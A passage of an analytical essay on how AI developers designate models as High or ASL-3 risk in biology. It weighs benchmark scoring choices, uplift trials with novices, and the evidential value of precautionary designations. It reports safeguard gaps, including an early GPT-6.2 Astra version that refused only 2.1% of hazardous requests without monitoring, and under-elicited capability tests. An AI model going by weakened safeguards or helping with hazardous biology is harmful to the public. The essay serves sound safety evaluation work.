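OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. An effect of 0.6 would be a gain of roughly 14 points on one quiz and 16 on the other, calculated from the published intervals. OpenAI then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. A value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence that it was.

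Failing such a test usually proves little, because a very small study would fail it too. But p-values this close to 1 are informative, because testing the opposite claim, that the effect was *smaller* than 0.6, would give about 0.05 and 0.01. OpenAI was therefore justified in ruling out a large effect, although the evidence from the first quiz was borderline. The data from that quiz are also consistent with a ten-point gain.

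A more basic limitation of the experiment as evidence about High capability is that participants used an early version of the product with its safeguards on. OpenAI reported the results as a test of those safeguards. If the agent refused a question, the novice got no help even if the underlying model knew the answer. The quizzes therefore support the claim that the product with safeguards gave novices little help, but they can't show whether the product needed those safeguards. Anthropic's planning trial used models without safeguards, so its 2.53× uplift for Claude Opus 4 and the 1.13× on OpenAI's first quiz aren't directly comparable.

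### Why the agent was High and o3 was not

OpenAI wrote on 15 April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. It released o3 the next day. By July it was describing its previous models as "on the cusp" of High.

The underlying model had changed little. The agent belongs to the same family as o3, and the two scored similarly where the agent's ability to gather information made no difference. The agent's tools account for more of its improvement, since SecureBio saw the clearest gains in research across many sources. But o3 could also browse the web, so the agent improved on a capability OpenAI already sold.

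The company's readiness had changed too. OpenAI had spent more than a year preparing its biological safeguards. When the UK AI Security Institute began trying to break them, it did so on o3, with an earlier version of the protections. OpenAI was therefore developing the safeguards on a model that it did not consider High. It had also forecast the designation in June. (Fortune (2025) called High OpenAI's "highest risk tier", overlooking the Critical category above it.)

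OpenAI explained that several small improvements can together push a model across the High threshold. That is true, and a company that waits for one dramatic jump may wait too long. This explains why some model had to be the first classified as High, but OpenAI could have used the same reasoning to start with o3 or to wait for GPT-5.

The similarity between the two models could mean that the agent was less dangerous than its designation suggests, or that o3 should have had the designation too. OpenAI would probably have struggled to rule out High capability for o3, which had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Under Anthropic's rule, o3 would probably have received the stricter protections. The most plausible explanation is that better tools moved the agent somewhat closer to an unclear threshold, and OpenAI now had protections it could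 switch on.

OpenAI still placed o3 below High when it released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, it trained a version of the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and reported that this version did worse than o3. A High designation for o3 would have made the release much harder to defend, since OpenAI cannot monitor or ban people who run a model on their own computers.

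### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. It wrote that gpt-5-thinking was "near the High threshold" in biology, although it was treating the model as High. "Near" suggests that the model was still below the threshold, so OpenAI was apparently treating it as more capable than it estimated.

OpenAI's models then improved a good deal, but the designation stayed precautionary. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every previously tested model on three of four knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded from four tests that its new model should be "precautionarily treated as High".

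| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four. It includes the tacit-knowledge test among the three only by treating every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a deliberately cautious upper limit. Astra declined to answer 16 of that test's 60 questions, and counting those as correct raises its score from 63.3% to 90%.

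The choice of threshold matters as well. For the other three tests, OpenAI used the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but here it used the higher consensus score. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% in 2025, so Astra would have narrowly passed that mark without any adjustment. So would ChatGPT agent and every earlier model that OpenAI compared with it. A company could get very different results from this test by making small, defensible scoring choices.

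The results on the published-protocol questions don't fit well with the view that the danger is now established. OpenAI's models scored below 54% in July 2025, and Astra was still below that fourteen months later. OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests Astra passed may have become saturated, and is considering dropping them. It wrote that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", so it accepts that evidence could still reverse the designation.

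A reader who stops at the assessment's summary could miss all this. OpenAI wrote there that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, and a few paragraphs later that it is "treating" the model as High. "Treating" is the more tentative wording and, as with Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.1, the better guide.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November 2026. OpenAI placed both at High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological ability, so GPT-6.2 Astra did not settle the matter. GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of the virology questions correctly, three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert average of about 22%, but it did worse on two other knowledge tests.

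SecureBio's more important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate monitoring switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests in one hazardous test. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the monitoring on, every version had refused them all. The designation gave outsiders something specific to check, though it did not guarantee that each new model would be as well protected as the last.

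OpenAI has looked for new ways to measure biological ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test that asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another test has the model run part of a simulated laboratory. Both concern what a capable scientist might do with the model, so they are more relevant to the Critical category than to the risk from novices.

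### Critical in cybersecurity but not in biology

A model is Critical in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. As of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had not rated any model Critical in biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High, which is below Critical.

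OpenAI based its judgement of GPT-6 Astra on four tests of biological prediction, and the model scored below the threshold on all of them. It came closest when predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of how mutations affect a human protein, it scored 0.40 against the same threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the thresholds were hard to set, and drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them.

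An older test that OpenAI was retiring shows how unreliable such measurements can be. Some interim versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software setting that each question had exactly one right answer. Astra still scored 0%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra's score is therefore poor evidence of either danger or its absence.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI resolved its uncertainty within months. In 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a coming model, wording much like Anthropic's for biology. It then found that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, and during one test it used two that nobody had reported.

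OpenAI could settle the question because it could let the model attempt the real task on an isolated computer, which nobody can responsibly do with a biological weapon. This suggests that biological designations have remained precautionary for so long mainly because the ability is hard to test, and that their cautious wording is weak evidence of how close the models are to the threshold.

### Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

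OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Other developers' decisions can therefore affect OpenAI's own, and in 2025 those decisions varied widely.

| 2025 | Model | Its developer's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI o3 | Below High |
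| May | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| May | Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 |
| July | Grok 4 | No capability designation |
| July | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning alert |
| August | gpt-oss-120b | Below High |
| August | gpt-5-thinking | Treated as High |

The differences in treatment are only loosely related to differences in ability. Claude Opus 4 and o3 came out five weeks apart, and both beat the average expert on SecureBio's virology test, but only Opus 4 got stricter protections. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that difference in protections reflects differences between the models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares what the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro include and omit, and these were among the most detailed reports of that spring.

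Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was partly a forecast, because the company's alerts are meant to go off before a model can reach the corresponding capability level between rounds of testing. A week later, OpenAI said gpt-5-thinking was "near" its own threshold but chose the stronger label, "High". In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert's capability level.

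xAI largely avoided the question of capability. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card only in August, with scores far above the expert average on the virology test. Its risk framework from the same month sets a limit on the model's behaviour instead: Grok should answer fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information. xAI also added filters for biological and chemical weapons. So a model with comparable scores got some of the same kinds of protection without any announcement that it might be dangerous, and a count of designations would leave it out.

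Meta's framework, published in February 2025, also has "high" and "critical" categories, but they work differently from OpenAI's. Meta asks whether a model would substantially help someone carry out a particular catastrophic scenario. It will not release a high-risk model until it has reduced the risk, and it will stop developing a critical-risk model. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 without announcing that either category applied.

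None of the twelve companies that METR counted as having safety frameworks in December 2025 was Chinese, although the Chinese developer Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all published the weights of leading models that year, and none announced a biological designation like ASL-3 or High. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that their models were safer, because a developer without a capability threshold cannot report that a model has crossed one. A developer that publishes its weights also cannot apply the monitoring and account bans that a designation would call for.

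## Evidence: how far a designation should change a reader's estimate of the danger

In 2025, two models of similar ability could receive different treatment because different companies had built them. A designation is therefore evidence about the company as well as the model. How far it should change a reader's estimate of the model's danger depends on how often companies designate dangerous models and how often they designate harmless ones.

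### The likelihood ratio of a designation

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The claim here is that a model, without its safeguards, would significantly help a novice obtain a biological weapon, and the observation is that its developer designated it. If companies designate dangerous models twice as often as harmless ones, the ratio is 2, and a reader who learns of a designation should double the odds of danger. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9.)

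Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that companies designate 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and companies designate 95 of those, along with 450 of the 900 harmless ones. A designated model therefore has a 95 in 545 chance of being dangerous, or about 17%. Equivalently, a designation multiplies the odds of danger by 95 ÷ 50 = 1.9, raising them from 1:9 to 1.9:9.

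In this example, the lack of a designation is much stronger evidence than a designation. Only 5 of the 455 undesignated models, or about 1%, are dangerous. A cautious rule should work like this, because it is meant to miss few dangerous models even if that means many false alarms. If Anthropic's tests were as good at catching dangerous models as the example assumes, its decision to clear Sonnet 4 may have been more informative than its decision to designate Opus 4.

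The result depends heavily on how many harmless models get the designation. All the figures below are illustrative and start from 10%.

| Dangerous models designated | Harmless models designated | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 51% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Nobody knows how often companies designate harmless models, because nobody knows which models are harmless. But a reader can use the share of new models that companies designate to work out an upper limit on how much a designation should raise their estimate of the danger. A designation can at most double the estimate if half of all comparable models get one, and can raise it by at most a quarter if four in five do.

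The designations of 2025 were therefore more informative than most of the later ones. Anthropic released two models on the same day in May 2025 and designated only one. Within about three months, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four developers went from saying that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities to saying that their best models might have them. One of the four, xAI, made no formal designation. By 2026 Anthropic was designating every model at least as capable as Opus 4, so anyone who knew that a new flagship model was coming could have predicted its designation. When a company designates every new frontier model, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a further designation should not change a reader's estimate of the danger.

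A reader who counts each designation as new evidence can greatly overestimate the danger. Five independent designations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, would raise a 10% estimate to 73%. But if all five follow from one rule and one old result, they amount to one piece of evidence and should raise the estimate only to about 17%.

A ratio of 1 is no reassurance either. It leaves the estimate wherever the other evidence has put it, and that could be high.

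### What the designation adds to the test results

Once a company has published its test results, its designation can add to the evidence only by reflecting what the company knew and withheld. A reader of the Claude 4 system card already has the 2.53× uplift in the planning trial and the 83% on a virology task, and should not count the ASL-3 designation as a further finding. A designation is more informative when the company publishes little else.

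Companies withhold a good deal of information. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic redacted one entire appendix, including the title. It also withheld the marking scheme for the planning trial.

Some outside organisations have more access to the models than the public does. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-5.5 with its biological content filters off from 2 to 9 April 2026, and SecureBio reported that the model beat every human expert on its knowledge tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had access to a version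 that had not learned to refuse.

Under its published terms for this work, SecureBio chooses its own methods and discloses any funding. Developers may ask it to redact confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds hazardous details and states whether doing so materially affects its conclusions. A reader can therefore give a report produced under these terms more weight than a company's summary of the same tests.

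This outside checking is patchy. For Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found no disclosed third-party assessment of the chemical and biological claims, though Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version to review for other risks. MCNAIR still agreed, based on the public evidence, that the model probably fell short of CB-2. METR (2026) saw non-public material when it reviewed the part of the February Risk Report on automated research. Its original review concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. That finding has no bearing on biology, but it is a reason not to assume that a company's private evidence fills the gaps in its public argument.

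Anthropic probably has no conclusive private evidence of danger. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions "healthy debate" inside the company about how large the risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it. Such evidence would presumably have settled at least some of that debate.

The same essay describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but a trial with eight people could have missed even a large effect. Both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many believe. That hint is weak because the procedures were fairly basic.

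Companies can also misjudge their own exposure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months its blocking filters had not covered its contractor platforms, to which about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had overlooked those platforms in its February report, and it changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can demand an outside review of these reports but had not done so.

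### "The company cannot rule it out, so the danger is real"

This argument needs four premises, and the weakest is one that people rarely state.

- **The company says it cannot rule out significant help to novices.** This is an accurate account of what Anthropic wrote about Opus 4.
- **It tried hard to rule this out.** This is only partly true, because Anthropic did not make it a priority for Opus 4.
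- **If a company cannot rule something out, it is probably true.** The argument fails here, because what a company can rule out depends on its tests as well as its model. A harmless model with Opus 4's scores would have led to the same announcement. In the worked example above, more than four in five designated models are harmless.
- **If the model would help a novice, a catastrophe is much more likely.** This needs its own evidence. An attacker would also need the intention, a laboratory, materials and a way past the model's safeguards.

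A precautionary designation shows only that a company with better access to its model than anyone else examined the possibility of danger and could not rule it out. That is a good reason to run better tests, but not enough to conclude that the danger is more likely than not.

### "There is no definitive evidence, so there is no danger"

The sceptic's version also starts from something true.

- **OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence.** This is what it wrote about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.
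- **If the model were dangerous, the company would have definitive evidence by now.** This is where the argument fails. Proof would require something like a large laboratory trial in which novices completed work close to that of building a weapon. In July 2025 only Anthropic, among seven developers, had reported a human uplift trial of any kind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and that trial took place on paper.
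- **Without proof, it is safe to assume that the danger is absent.** This would be reasonable if proof were as easy to get as it is in cybersecurity.

A lack of evidence counts against a claim to the extent that we would expect to find evidence if the claim were true. For example, a reader might think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If companies' tests would produce proof for 2% of dangerous models and never for harmless ones, learning that there is no proof should lower the reader's estimate to 9.8%.

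A stronger sceptical argument is that novices would fail in the laboratory no matter what help they got from a chatbot. Written tests cannot settle this because they don't measure practical laboratory skill.

### Epoch AI's review of the tests

Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed how eight developers test their models for biological risk. Their review for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had reached its decision and whether existing tests were strong evidence that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons.

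As far as Ho and Berg could tell, four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run such tests. Meta had mentioned tests but given almost no detail. The other three relied heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Models had quickly passed the human experts on most of the public benchmarks and were approaching full marks. Ho and Berg were unsure what this implied, because the questions were very different from real work. Some resembled a science quiz. Others asked the model to find errors that the question-writers had planted in published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

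Ho and Berg thought SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was much more informative, because it targets practical know-how. They thought Anthropic was probably wrong to call it saturated, since the highest score at the time, o3's 43.8%, was about twice the expert average but left plenty of room for improvement. The high scores on this test were the best benchmark evidence of danger, though Ho and Berg remained wary of inferring uplift from question-and-answer tests.

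Ho and Berg found the other tests too opaque to judge. Their main example was the planning trial, for which Anthropic had not given the range of the scale or defined "raw uplift". They had to guess at a formula and suggested the gain divided by the assisted score. On that definition, a 5× uplift is exactly 0.8, so Anthropic's two thresholds for significant risk would be equivalent. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy protects the public, but doubted that this explained omissions like the range of a scale.

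Companies were also hard to compare because developers rarely ran their private tests on one another's models. Nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although Ho and Berg considered o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4.

Sceptics' two main objections are that weapons work depends on physical skill and that it requires a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg found that the tests barely covered either. They suspected that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also noted that many people already have access to laboratories.

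The reviewers concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests revealed so little either way. But the results did make the danger plausible, so the reviewers judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because a precaution can be justified before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The review supports Anthropic's decision, but a legislator can't cite it as a finding that Opus 4 was dangerous.

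### Could companies have missed dangerous models?

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises companies' decisions not to designate models. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat experts on three of four biological tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it placed the model below High. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

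If this criticism is right, the lack of a designation was much less reassuring in 2025 than in the worked example. Suppose companies designated only 60% of dangerous models and still designated 50% of harmless ones. Of 490 undesignated models, 40 would then be dangerous, or about 8% instead of the example's 1%. A designation would raise the reader's estimate only from 10% to 12%.

Companies can also miss a model's dangerous abilities by testing it with too few attempts, too little computing time or the wrong tools. According to AI Lab Watch, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better set-up and raised one score from 5% to 100%.

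MCNAIR raised a similar concern about a biological sequence-design task for Mythos 5.1. The model had a budget of one million tokens (the units of text that models process), which would cost a customer about $50. MCNAIR estimated that the human participants received two to ten times as many resources. Such errors make models look less capable than they are, so they weaken a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability more than a finding that it has one.

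### The STREAM reporting standard

Outsiders could check more of this if companies described their tests more fully. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a system card should state, for example, which scores would rule a capability in or out, whether the company set those scores before the test, and which safeguards were on.

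The standard also lets a company leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the system card. A legislator could ask for this arrangement without asking anyone to publish dangerous information.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), three of the standard's creators applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

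| Report | Best-reported test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Seven of the criteria went unmet in every report. No company gave a sample question, a full account of how it got the best performance from its model, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. Without that statement, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a designation depended on the test results.

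If a company omits details of how it tested its models, its results can hide differences between them. OpenAI asked o3 and the older o1 to pick a single correct answer to each question on SecureBio's virology test, and reported that both scored 59%. When SecureBio used its harder format, in which a model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reviewers added the human scores that Google DeepMind had left out. The model outscored experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the humans took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

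STREAM grades only how well a company reports its tests, so one could describe a poor test perfectly and get full marks. It also covers only benchmarks, not expert red-teaming or human trials. Anthropic's score therefore did not reflect the planning trial or the Deloitte experts' opinions, which were some of the most important evidence on Opus 4.

### Better measurements of uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, cover the trials that STREAM leaves out. They judge that existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, suffer from samples that are too small, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods.

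They recommend at least three groups: people with ordinary tools, people with the model, and the model working alone. The last group shows whether participants contribute anything or just pass on the model's output. Anthropic reported no model-only group for its planning trial, so it is hard to tell whether Opus 4 helped people write better plans or mostly wrote the plans for them.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the same ratio that Anthropic used. The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead when few people succeed without help. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both count as fivefold. If nobody succeeds unaided, a single assisted success makes the uplift infinite, which they would treat as a reason for the highest scrutiny. Readers also need the raw success rates.

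A trial should also be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of such an effect, a much looser limit than Anthropic's 2.8×. If a trial finds no clear difference, they want researchers to test whether the data rule out an effect large enough to worry about. OpenAI did something similar with its novice quizzes, but it tested a product with its safeguards on.

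They suggest that researchers register their plans confidentially with government AI institutes before collecting data, so that nobody can move the threshold afterwards. To avoid running a new trial for every release, they would predict uplift from benchmark scores and run further trials when the prediction looks worrying. Uplift would be difficult to predict from saturated benchmarks.

A good trial would be far more informative than a designation. If it had a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 19 and would raise a 10% estimate to 68%. A negative result would lower that 10% to 0.6%. These figures assume that the trial measures the dangerous ability itself, but researchers would have to use a proxy task. The estimate should therefore move less, by an amount that depends on how well success at harmless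 laboratory work predicts success with a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether results on one harmless task predict results on similar ones, but nobody can safely check whether they predict success with a weapon.

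## Danger: what independent trials and observed misuse show

When Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4, most publicly available experiments had found little or no uplift. Concern had grown in 2023, when a classroom exercise at MIT showed that chatbots could name candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour and suggest ways to get them. Researchers then tested whether chatbots offered more than the internet did. OpenAI's 100-person study found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, too small to be statistically significant. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans teams wrote with and without a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews this history. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack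 compared with internet access, and a US government commission had written much the same in January 2024.

Those findings are about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the participants only had to write answers and plans. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had people do laboratory work, but its eight participants were too few for a conclusive result. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. The results came out in February 2026.

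### The 2025 laboratory trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. For eight weeks from late June 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to chatbots as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

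The participants had five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core workflow, which models the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their supplies from a list that included things they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

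The chatbots available throughout the trial included Gemini 2.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's first designated model. For the last two weeks, from 7 August, participants also had GPT-5, which OpenAI was treating as High. The models' safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous biology, were off. This makes the trial more relevant to the designations than OpenAI's novice quizzes, which tested a product with its safeguards on.

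The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The study was not wholly independent of the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication, but neither had authority over the design.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
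|---|---|---|---|
| Core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner, a significant difference among all participants (P = 0.02). Its success rate was also higher, but that difference was significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Both results come from a long list of comparisons, so they are suggestive at best.

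Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The models seem to have been good at helping people start and make progress, but much less good at helping them finish.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.) For the core workflow as a whole, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

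### Nine successes among 153 people

The trial was larger than earlier public laboratory studies, which had ten participants or fewer. But only nine people finished the core workflow, four in one group and five in the other, which is too few for a precise comparison. The raw counts are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

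The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, many more than did. At the success rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

The trial's negative result is decent evidence against a very large effect on this kind of work and weak evidence against a moderate one. Suppose a reader initially saw a 10% chance that these models triple a novice's odds and a 90% chance that they do nothing. A trial with a 5% false-alarm rate comes back negative 95% of the time if the models do nothing and 27% of the time if they triple the odds, so a negative result should lower the reader's estimate from 10% to about 3%. If the reader's concern was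 a doubling instead, the estimate should fall from 10% to 7%. The actual result is a little more reassuring because the model group did worse.

The trial also tested only the models available during one summer. A trial co-author, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author estimated that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and proposed running such trials about every six months, because the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it are too short for one.

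How much the trial's age matters depends on why participants failed. Newer models might do much better if the problem was bad advice, but better advice would not have helped participants who lacked the manual skill. To find out why they failed, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any bench work.

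The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 went into their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and the 12 who succeeded are 41% of that group.

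If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, twice the actual number. This is a rough upper guess, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways too.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 avoid several of the serious errors in the 2025 advice and answer badly written questions better. A model that gives novices wrong advice poses little danger, so the reanalysis supports the view that Opus 4 gave little practical help in the laboratory. Because newer models avoid some of those errors, the trial offers much less reassurance about Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. However, better advice in a transcript does not show that novices would succeed in the laboratory, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

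### Why 2.62 does not clear Opus 4

Anthropic had set 2.8× as the limit of acceptable uplift in its planning trial. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial has an upper bound of 2.62, which is below that limit but does not necessarily show that Opus 4 was within it.

The two numbers measure different things. Anthropic divided one group's average score for a written plan by another's, and a plan could earn credit for its good parts even if it would have failed overall. Hong and colleagues compared success rates, so a participant who got nine-tenths of the way through a task counted as a failure. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made critical failures, so an all-or-nothing standard would have produced a score of zero both with and without Opus 4, and no ratio could have been calculated.

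The participants also did different work. Anthropic asked its participants to plan the whole route to a weapon, including how to acquire materials. Participants in the laboratory trial didn't have to acquire anything, because the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory. The laboratory trial also didn't produce a result for Opus 4 in particular, because participants could switch freely between three companies' models.

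Even if the scales were the same, the comparison would be between the top of one range and a limit that Anthropic applied to a central estimate. It is more natural to compare the central estimates, which are 1.42× in the laboratory and 2.53× on paper. They suggest that chatbots help people write about biology more than they help them do it.

### Uplift at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy, and alternated between using chatbots and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They mostly did one coding task each, with or without chatbots.

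The abstract describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", a figure repeated in later summaries, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four tests, and novices with models beat experts on three of them. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%.

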